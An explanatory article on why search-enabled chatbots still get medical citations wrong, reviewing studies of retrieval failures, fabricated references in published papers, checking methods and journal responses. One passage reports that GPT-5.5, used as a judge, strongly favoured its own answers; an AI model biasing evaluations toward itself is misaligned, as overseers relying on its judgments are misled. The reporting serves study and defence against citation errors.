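A chatbot that searches before it answers can copy a reference from a database instead of recalling it from what it learned in training. This prevents many invented references, but the answer may still get a real paper's details wrong or cite the paper for a claim it does not support.

### From question to citation

Suppose a doctor asks whether a phone call from a pharmacist after discharge keeps older patients out of hospital. Suppose also that the best evidence is the fictional trial from the discharge-note example, in which such calls did not reduce readmissions. A typical system answers in six steps, and each can fail.

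1. **Query.** The model decides whether to search and turns the question into search terms. If it writes "pharmacist call reduces readmissions", the results may favour papers that report a benefit.
2. **Search.** A search engine or database returns a list of results. The trial may be missing because it is too new for the index or because the publisher's site blocks automated readers.
3. **Selection.** The software keeps the results that best match the query. A trial of calls from nurses, or a pilot study by the same pharmacists, may rank above the right paper.
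4. **Reading.** The model receives the selected text, often only an abstract or a few passages. A passage from the trial's introduction may describe what earlier studies found, and the model may take this for the trial's own result.
5. **Writing.** The model writes the answer token by token. It can reverse a finding, leave out a condition or add something from memory.
6. **Attaching the citation.** The model or the software links sentences to sources. A correct sentence can get the wrong link, and a single link at the end of a paragraph may seem to cover sentences that the source does not support.

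If the query, search or selection fails, the model lacks the right paper and may add a reference from memory, which is an extrinsic error. Misreporting a trial it did receive is an intrinsic error.

Rao and Callison-Burch recorded how three models searched when asked for complete references to named papers. The models searched for 97.4% of the papers. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them highly cited, and still got 85.1% of their reference fields right. Consulting more sources did not make a model more accurate. GPT-5 retrieved a median of 50 sources per paper and got 81.4% of fields right overall, while Gemini 3 Flash retrieved a median of eight and got 88.9% right.

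Across the three models, 84.2% of fields were correct when a model had searched. Rao and Callison-Burch believe that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them. They could not confirm this, because the companies' interfaces do not show where each detail came from.

### What search changes

Researchers at Stanford University built a system called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources cited in medical answers support what the answers say. Four of them reported the preprint results from early 2024 in *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The models tested are long out of date, but SourceCheckup checks separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the answer, which most studies of references do not do.

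The system generated 1,200 questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for doctors on the reference site UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered the questions and gave web addresses as sources. The system split each answer into separate statements, and GPT-4 made more than 40,000 comparisons between statements and sources. Physicians also reviewed hundreds of statements. GPT-4's judgments matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

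A large share of the web addresses from the four models without search did not work. GPT-4 with search did not have this problem, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The models without search did worse, and only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers had full support. GPT-4 with search did worse on questions based on the Reddit forum, which most resemble what patients ask. Only 30% of its answers to those questions had full support.

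In one answer, GPT-4 with search stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, although its source concluded the opposite. This is an intrinsic hallucination if the model had the relevant passage in its input. In another answer, it recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current in both directions and use less energy, so it neither supported nor contradicted the recommendation. This error is therefore extrinsic, even though the source is real. Search shifts errors towards the intrinsic type but does not eliminate extrinsic ones.

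SourceCheckup counted a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supported it. A statement with the wrong source attached could count as supported if the right one appeared elsewhere in the answer, so more than 30% of individual citations may have failed to support their statements.

A later test shows that web search does not guarantee real references. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) enabled web search and asked ChatGPT how to treat open fractures, in which a wound connects to the broken bone. They then asked for three PubMed references for each of the 15 topics in its answer. Of the 45 references, 11 were fully accurate, 19 were real articles with errors in the details, and 15 could not be verified as PubMed articles. Those 15 were not necessarily fabricated, because the category included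 books and guidelines.

All 30 articles that the two surgeons could identify were relevant to their topics, though a relevant article may still not support the sentence that cites it. Eight of the 11 accurate references were the same review, which ChatGPT cited under eight topics, so only four of the 36 different sources had entirely correct details. Asking for three references per topic may have led ChatGPT to repeat some sources and invent others. Kutluay and Kondil could not tell whether ChatGPT had searched, so the result shows what a user may receive with search enabled but does not measure how well search works.

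### Free chatbots and clinical tools

Gao and colleagues' comparison of five free chatbots also shows how often a chatbot identifies a paper but gives the wrong number for it. Each chatbot supplied 400 references between July and December 2025.

| Chatbot | Correct DOI | Correct PMID | Correct Google Scholar link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 253 | 146 | 346 |
| ChatGPT | 193 | 131 | 220 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 33 | 177 |
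| Perplexity | 55 | 35 | 47 |
| Gemini | 53 | 27 | 56 |

Grok gave a correct Google Scholar link for 346 references but a correct PMID for only 146, so many of its references were probably real papers with a wrong or missing PMID. Only 11.2% of its references were complete misses. Perplexity did poorly even though it is built around web search.

Gao and colleagues do not report which chatbots searched, so these results cannot separate the effect of search from differences between models. They also list DeepSeek's model as GPT-4, an OpenAI model, so it is unclear which version they tested.

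Specialised clinical tools do better at citing papers that exist. The best-studied is OpenEvidence. Martyniuk and McNeil report in *OpenEvidence* (2026) that its chief executive calls it a search engine and says it provides sources for every query. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* covers a birth condition affecting the opening of the urethra. Two reviewers in that study verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations and classified 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and five of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no fabricated citations, but 34 of its 40 mentioned guidelines too generally to identify a document.

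*Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, a study of writing about eye surgery and related subjects, also gave OpenEvidence the highest score for literature support. That one score covered both whether the references were real and whether they were relevant. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Uruguay and Oman, searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions. They rated 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave a lower score, 75%, for argument and evidence. The clinicians co-wrote the study, and their ratings cover whole answers, not individual citations.

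*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. In June 2026, 149 US doctors compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, without knowing which system had written them. The three general models could search the web. The percentage of comparisons OpenEvidence won was 24.7 points higher than the percentage it lost for accuracy, and 38.8 points higher for the quality of its sources.

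The result for sources is weaker evidence than it seems. In the main analysis, the doctors saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge the sources from how the answers described them. A smaller group saw the citations and gave similar ratings. But doctors typically spent about two minutes rating each pair on five qualities, so they can hardly have checked many claims against the cited papers. They also barely agreed more than chance on which answer was easier to verify (Cohen's kappa was 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

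The authors do not work for OpenEvidence, but the company emailed the survey and collected the data, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted finished the evaluation. The questions also came from OpenEvidence's users. Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which general models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT. In both studies, the kind of tool that had supplied the questions performed better. The source of the questions cannot fully explain OpenEvidence's win, because it also won on a separate public set of questions, though by a smaller margin of 14.1 points for accuracy.

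### Copying the whole record

If a model finds the right paper but writes the wrong digits, the obvious remedy is to take the citation details directly from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with clibib, a program that accepts a DOI, PMID, web address or title and returns the publisher's record without using a language model.

In one arrangement, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use clibib while searching the web. In the other, all three models first wrote a reference with web search alone. The software then fetched the database record, and the model revised its reference in a separate step. It was told to replace its own details with those from the record if the titles matched.

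| Method | Models | Correct fields | References correct in every field | Correct fields that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | All three | 83.6% | 50.9% | – |
| clibib during the search | GPT-5 and Claude | 85.3% | About 70% | 4.8% |
| Revision after the search | All three | 91.5% | 78.3% | 0.8% |

The first two rows cover different models. GPT-5 and Claude averaged 80.9% accuracy with web search alone, and access to clibib during the search raised that by 4.4 points. Separate revision was better for both models, reaching 92.5% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for Claude.

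Part of that advantage may come from the test's design. In the revision setup, the software looked up each paper using the web address or DOI from the researchers' own data. In the other setup, the models had to find the address or DOI themselves, as they would for a doctor who remembers only a title.

The program's data source also supplied much of the answer key, which could have exaggerated the gains. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore repeated the analysis for the three fields in which they had compared the key with PubMed or another independent database. The gain from revision was slightly larger in those fields, at 9.8 points instead of 8.0, so the shared source does not seem to explain the improvement.

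Revision rarely helped when a model had chosen the wrong paper altogether. Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty references had this error, mostly for medical or little-cited papers, and revision fully corrected two of the 14. This was partly because the model was instructed to keep its own reference if the titles differed.

An even simpler method is to have software copy the reference instead of the model. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an experiment by Szeider (2026) on 104 computer science papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search produced a perfect reference for 28.2% of them, compared with 82.7% when software exported the chosen database record directly. When the model read the record and rewrote it, it left out the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time. A medical chatbot could let the model choose a PubMed record and have software print the reference. That would prevent errors in the reference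 details, but the model could still misreport what the paper found.

### Checking a reference by hand

A clinician can check a reference in four steps.

1. **Open the identifier.** Enter the PMID in PubMed or the DOI at doi.org. If nothing opens, search for the title.
2. **Compare the title and authors** with the record, then the journal and year. If the title differs, search PubMed for the exact title from the answer before rejecting the reference.
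3. **Read the abstract.** Note who the patients were, what treatment they received, what the researchers compared it with, and what they found.
4. **Test the claim against it.** Check the patients, treatment, dose, outcome and direction of the effect separately. If the abstract does not mention one of them, look in the full text, and treat the claim as unconfirmed until then.

Opening a reference's identifier is not enough to check it. ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane a reference to "Homocysteine and bone metabolism" with the PMID 12352394, which belongs to a urology paper on titanium staples. Because the titles do not match, the next step is to search for the title in the reference. That search returns no such article, so the reference is fabricated.

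The doctor should then look for evidence on the claim itself, because the reference was its only support. In this case, the claim about vitamin K was also wrong.

A reference with the wrong identifier can still be worth keeping. Kutluay and Kondil found that ChatGPT had cited a well-known review of bone and joint infection with the identifier of an unrelated article. A doctor who searched for the title would find the review, and could then correct the identifier and read the abstract.

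A reference can be correct in every detail and still point to the wrong paper. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5 for a 2016 publication on how the site of relapse affects outcomes after surgery to remove a kidney and ureter because of cancer. GPT-5 returned a different paper, from the same year and first author, about patients whose cancer came back in the bladder after that operation. The journal, volume, pages and DOI were all correct for the paper it returned. A doctor looking for evidence on relapse at other sites could open the DOI, compare the titles and find nothing wrong. They would notice the problem only when comparing the abstract with the claim.

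In the defibrillator error, too, the source was real and on the right subject, but it covered a different type of machine from the one in the recommendation. Bernstein and colleagues did not judge whether the papers supported the answers, so they call their figure of 49.34% fully correct ChatGPT-5 references an upper bound on reliability.

A doctor with little time should start with the references behind claims that would change a patient's treatment.

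### Automatic checks

Naser tested three automatic filters on references that ten models produced without search. Two of the filters keep only the references that recur when a user puts the same question to several models, or to one model several times, because invented references tend to vary. The table shows how many titles Naser could confirm in scholarly indexes.

| How often the title appeared | Share confirmed |
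|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| In two or three runs | 88.9% |

Naser does not state whether these percentages exclude the prompts that supplied a list of candidate papers. If those prompts are included, the percentages may be too high for ordinary use, because models given the same list will often cite the same real papers regardless of what they learned in training.

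The detailed results are consistent with such an effect. Naser also reports confirmation rates of 91.8% for titles named by three models, 92.1% for four and 97% for five or more. For the combined rate to be 95.6%, about 70% of these titles must have been named by five or more models. Supplied lists would produce many such titles, but so would famous papers. A fair test would use only answers that the models gave from memory.

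Both filters also discard real papers. Models' references overlap most often for famous papers, so a correct reference to a little-cited study of a rare disease may appear only once. In the three-day test by Pastucha and colleagues, a filter that required a paper to appear every day would have rejected the original guideline paper for at least 80% of the topics.

A model can also repeat an invented reference, which makes it look real. ChatGPT's second list of homocysteine references repeated the invented titles from the first, but the first list was still in its input, so the repetition was not independent evidence. Starting a new conversation for each attempt avoids this problem. Models from the same developer are not fully independent either. The overlap between the titles from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for most pairs of models.

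Naser's third filter is a classifier that needs no database. It uses only 27 features of a reference's text, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and the format of the DOI. It labelled 79.1% of references correctly. Labelling every reference as real would have been correct for 58.3%, the share of confirmed references in the data.

The classifier scored 0.876 on models it had trained on, using the same measure that Chen and colleagues used for their probes, where guessing gives 0.5. On models it had not seen, it averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. A doctor using a newly released model could not know in advance how well the classifier would work on it.

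The classifier relies on patterns that can be wrong in individual cases. Unconfirmed references had fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07), were slightly more recent, and contained "et al." in 5% of cases, compared with 22% of confirmed ones. The classifier could flag a real new trial because its author list was shortened, or accept an invented reference with a long list. The training data also included the prompts with supplied papers, so some of these patterns may reflect how the lists were formatted. Many of the references Naser counted as hallucinated were real papers with wrong details, so the classifier does not specifically detect nonexistent papers.

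None of the three filters checks whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. If five models cite the same real trial for a benefit that the trial did not find, the reference passes all three filters. The filters are also least useful for models that search well, because these models rarely invent papers but may misreport them. Agreement between chatbots means little if they all found the same misleading web page.

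Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a program that reads both. SourceCheckup used GPT-4 for this. *Med-V1* (2026) describes small language models built to judge whether biomedical evidence supports a claim. In its analysis of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, a program extracts every factual claim with its full reference. The program lists a claim with several references once for each, so each reference can be judged separately. This could catch a wrongly attached citation that SourceCheckup would accept because another source in the answer supports the claim.

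A language model acting as judge can be biased. Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons. The models usually picked the same best system as the doctors but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Those comparisons rated the quality of whole answers, so the models may be better at judging whether a passage supports a sentence. It still seems wise not to let a model be the only judge of its own citations. Even a reliable judge can assess only the text it receives. If that text is an abstract and the claim concerns a side effect reported only in the full article, someone has to obtain the article.

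## Invented references in medical journals and clinical decisions

Authors who take references from a language model do not always check them, and journals often miss the invented ones. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who later led the test of 26 models, nearly published an invented reference after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz had checked the references, but the journal's editor questioned one that turned out not to exist. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026) that this near miss led to an audit of published papers (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*).

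### An audit of 2.5 million papers

*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), covers 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central's Open Access subset, dated January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The papers contain 125.6 million references, and the team checked only the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PubMed identifier (PMID).

1. **Comparison.** Software fetched the record for each PMID, compared it with the details in the paper and flagged any mismatch.
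2. **Pattern detection.** A program removed mismatches that arose when software split the reference into fields.
3. **Screening by a language model.** Claude 3.5 Haiku set aside differences in wording. One paper, for example, cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", a loose version of the title of a real article on people with intellectual disabilities.
4. **Title search.** The team looked for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference missing from all four counted as fabricated. One that existed but had the wrong identifier counted as an error.

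This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. Three reviewers independently assessed 500 entries, and the system's precision was 91%. If that holds for the whole set, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms. The team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, called the findings serious but said the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

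| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

One in 277 is about 36 papers per 10,000, so an affected paper in early 2026 had 1.6 fabricated references on average. Over the whole period, 2,564 of the affected papers (91%) had one or two, and 246 had three or more.

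CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes one of the worst cases, a 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal on surgical techniques for connecting the ureters to the bowel to divert urine. Of the 30 references checked, 18 were fabricated. All 18 fit this narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024.

Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, against 10.6 for other papers. These figures probably count affected papers, because overall there were 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. Reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz pointed out to 林. A list with 57% more references would produce roughly the same 57% difference in rates even if the risk per reference were identical, so the difference does not show that review writers are more careless.

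At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Publishers had acted on about 45. Some of the others were only weeks old, so their journals had had little time to respond.

### A much larger estimate

Zhao and colleagues used a different method and got a far higher number. They audited 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, which host papers before or without peer review. They searched for each title in two scholarly indexes. They then used a language model to remove websites and other non-academic sources and to repair badly extracted titles, and searched for the rest in Google Scholar.

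Even before ChatGPT existed, some references matched no indexed record because of formatting errors or gaps in the indexes. The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022 and then rose. The team used a regression to estimate the excess over the earlier baseline and interpreted this excess as hallucination. They did not classify any individual reference as invented.

| Repository | Main subjects | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
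|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine (peer-reviewed) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references. The data ended in August, so part of this total is a projection that assumes the trends continued until December.

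A share of 0.27%, at about 51 references per paper, means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, about 27 times fewer. Differences in subject cannot explain the gap between the two audits, because almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central.

Most of the gap probably comes from the rule that a reference needed a PMID. An article that does not exist has no PMID of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could detect an invented reference only if it carried another article's number. A model may have supplied that number, or, as a reader suggested in a comment on Retraction Watch's report, software at the publisher or PubMed Central may have attached the PMID of a similar article. Either way, many invented references must be among the 23% that the team excluded, along with real books and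 websites.

The regression could also overestimate the number of invented references, because it attributes the whole rise in unmatched references to hallucination, including any real papers whose titles a model has reworded too heavily for the search to recognise. The *Lancet* team's filters were designed to remove such cases. Misworded titles were common in the earlier comparison of citations from six models, so they could be a substantial part of the rise. The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum, apart from its false alarms, and the regression as a rough estimate of all titles that no longer lead to a real work.

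### Why the numbers rose

Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause of the increase from their data, but they point to its timing. Language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. The researchers would therefore expect papers written with these models to reach PubMed Central from mid-2024, when the rate began to climb steeply. But 200 days after ChatGPT's release is June 2023, so the publication delay explains less than half of the time between the release and the steep increase. The rest may be the time authors took to adopt the tools and write the papers.

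Zhao and colleagues also date the steepest rise to mid-2024, and suggest that it followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that generate citations automatically. These tools may invent a smaller share of their references than a model working from memory, but they could still add more invented references to the literature if authors use them to generate far more references overall.

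Zhao's team also found more direct evidence that language models are involved. Hallucination rates were higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (*r* = 0.441), and the same was true of individual papers. The team did not run this test on medical papers. In PubMed Central, papers with hallucinated references had last authors who had published 27.4% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers. Inexperienced authors know less of the literature and may be slower to notice a title that does not exist.

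Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may explain some of the rise. The *Lancet* team found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use language models, so the two explanations overlap.

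The rate could rise if PubMed Central adds journals that check references poorly, even if authors behave no differently. Tracking the same set of journals from 2023 to 2026 would separate this effect from the others. Weak journals are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. In Zhao's data, the lowest-impact journals had the highest rates and the highest-impact journals had the lowest, but the large group between them showed no consistent trend.

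References to nonexistent works are also older than ChatGPT. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) traced one that looked like a typical hallucination and found it in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Zhao's method subtracts a baseline to account for such cases. The *Lancet* audit does not, so some of the fabricated references it counted, especially those from 2023, may have nothing to do with AI.

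Authors can introduce invented references without asking a model to find any. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain in July 2026. The authors had given Microsoft Copilot a set of PubMed IDs to turn into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so published references could not be found in public databases.

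### From a review article to a patient

An invented reference could affect a patient if a review cites it for some claim, a systematic review or guideline relies on that review, and a doctor follows the guideline.

The first step is well documented, since both audits found such references in peer-reviewed medical papers. On the next step, Topaz told 林 that there is evidence of paper-mill articles in the systematic reviews behind guidelines. Those articles exist, though. An invented article would be harder to include as a study in a systematic review, because the reviewers have to obtain each study to extract its results. Invented sources are more likely to reach a review through a real paper that relies on them for its background or argument. Tay warns that reviews can repeatedly summarise and cite one unreliable paper until its claims look like a consensus.

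Neither audit identified a treatment recommendation that depends on an invented reference, and neither followed patients. Topaz said in a Columbia University press release, quoted by CIDRAP, that the discovery "directly impacts patients", but told 林 that the team had not tracked outcomes, could not quantify any harm and would not claim it. The reports on the retracted papers do not describe an injured patient either. Harm to patients is a plausible risk, but these studies were not designed to detect it.

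### Doctors who read false abstracts

A false claim is more likely to change treatment if doctors don't recognise it. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each rated four abstracts that GPT-5 had written in its Thinking mode, and said whether they would act on each one. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

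| Abstract | Would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claim | 31 | 9 |
| False claim | 23 | 17 |

The doctors would have acted on 78% of the accurate abstracts and 58% of the false ones, so they were 1.35 times as likely to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one (the likelihood ratio). If half of all abstracts are accurate, as in this study, 57% of those a doctor would act on are accurate. The ratio's 95% confidence interval, 0.98 to 1.85, includes 1, the value at which doctors would be equally likely to act on accurate and false abstracts.

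The doctors gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They gave the abstracts they would act on higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. Yesil concludes that persuasive writing drove their decisions, but the scores cannot establish this, because a doctor who already believed a claim might have rated its abstract as more accurate and better organised.

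The study included only 20 doctors, so its percentages are imprecise, and it recorded what they said they intended to do rather than actual treatment decisions. The abstracts also contained false findings, whereas an invented reference in a chatbot's answer is usually just a title and a journal, which a doctor can look up. The study is more relevant to cases where nobody looks up the reference and the doctor has to judge the claim by how it reads.

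NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes another trial, in which the AI's errors affected doctors' reasoning more directly. The 44 participants, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, an older model. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% consulted the model, and the group with flawed suggestions did significantly worse. The trial tested faulty clinical advice, not faulty references, but it suggests that training in AI does not fully protect doctors from convincing errors.

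### Do invented references return to the models?

Topaz worries most about a cycle in which later papers repeat invented references and developers train new models on those papers. So far, there is stronger evidence that invented references have contaminated databases than that they have contaminated models.

Google Scholar creates entries, marked "[CITATION]", for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented article can get an entry. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of references with such an entry but no traceable publication had risen steeply since 2024 in all four repositories. A doctor or a chatbot that searches Google Scholar for an invented title may therefore find it listed. PubMed is safer for checking references because it does not build its records from reference lists.

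These entries also make invented references harder to count. Zhao's team accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, and the *Lancet* team counted a reference as fabricated only if it was missing from Google Scholar as well. Both audits could therefore have missed the invented references that authors had copied most often.

In the 26-model test, models hardly ever repeated known fabricated references from published papers. This is expected, because models recall rarely cited papers poorly and most invented titles presumably appear in print only once or twice. Many of the fabrications were also too recent for the older models to have seen. The test is good evidence that this feedback from published papers to models was rare up to mid-2026, but it cannot rule out that a later model will memorize a frequently copied fabrication.

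A model that searches the web can repeat a false claim after finding it on just one page. *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (Kumar, 2026) discusses bixonimania, a fictional disease that chatbots treated as real. After *Nature* reported on it in April 2026, many chatbots quickly began to answer that the disease was fictional. Retraining a large model takes much longer, so the chatbots probably found the news coverage through search, or their developers added a correction.

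New invented references may also become rarer. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the 2023 test by Walters and Wilder with newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated references, but some other recent models still did. The prompts were mostly on topics outside medicine and were probably easier than a request for a source on a narrow clinical point. Any improvement will take time to appear in published papers, because publication is slow and some authors use older or weaker models. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the invented references already in print will not disappear when AI gets better.

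### Correct or retract?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued in a commentary published with the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They wrote that authors are responsible for the entire content of a paper, and that retractions might make others check their references more carefully.

David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the study's results. Topaz similarly would retract a paper such as the surgical one, with 18 fabrications among 30 references, but would correct a paper with one or two that are incidental to its findings. Topaz believes many of these smaller cases are honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool had written.

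The two sides disagree about what an invented reference reveals. Resnik and Topaz care most about whether the paper's conclusions still hold. A trial's results do not change because its introduction cites a nonexistent article on how common the disease is. Bauchner and Rivara also consider what the reference shows about the authors, who cannot have read an article that does not exist and may have been equally careless elsewhere.

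Real references added in a correction may support a paper's text, but they are not the evidence on which the author originally based it, and this supports the stricter position. In one case, a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* paper on mental health after bowel surgery did not exist. According to Retraction Watch, the author then supplied a second list, which contained more nonexistent sources, and finally a list of real ones.

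Retracting every affected paper would remove some sound studies. About 9% of the references flagged in the audit may be false alarms, so journals would have to check each case by hand. Automatic retraction would also punish an invented reference more severely than an unsupported citation, which can mislead readers just as badly and rarely leads to a retraction. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations the bigger problem, and says researchers are far from being able to detect them. For a paper with one incidental fabrication, a visible correction and a check of all the other references seem proportionate. Retraction makes more sense when the invented references support the main argument or are so numerous that readers cannot trust the rest.

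### What journals do

After publication, current practice is closer to Resnik's position than to a fixed rule, but some journals are stricter before publication. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal rejects manuscripts with inappropriate hallucinated references, even when it has already begun the process of accepting the manuscript. It may also contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread there. Software screens submissions for references it cannot verify, and editors check again later, but Kleinert said current tools do not reliably catch the most realistic inventions.

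Taylor & Francis sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if the references make up more than a small proportion or undermine the paper. PLOS was still exploring options for screening all its journals in May 2026. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent and the author's institution has to judge intent. 李 and 梅 report that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said the journals already used automated checks and had found no fake references in their published papers.

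Ordinary peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The *Lancet* team therefore wants publishers to run automatic checks before peer review. It also recommends that indexes attach warnings to affected papers, that research integrity databases list fabricated references as a separate category, and that publishers screen what they have already published. Topaz considers the checks before peer review the most urgent measure and the screening of published papers the hardest, because checking millions of old papers is expensive and no institution wants to take responsibility for it.

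Journals vary greatly in how quickly they act on known cases. *PNAS* retracted its commentary after nine months. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a September 2025 paper in May 2026, after finding that the author had used AI to find sources without verifying them. It also found signs of manipulated peer review. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a May editorial by a journal's own editors, who could not explain how the fake references got there.

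In November 2025, the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article that criticised PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research, as open to misuse. PubPeer users soon pointed out five references in the article that did not appear to exist. One credited a *Nature* article to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, who had not written it. Retraction Watch reported a year later that the journal had still not updated the paper (*A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference*, 2026).
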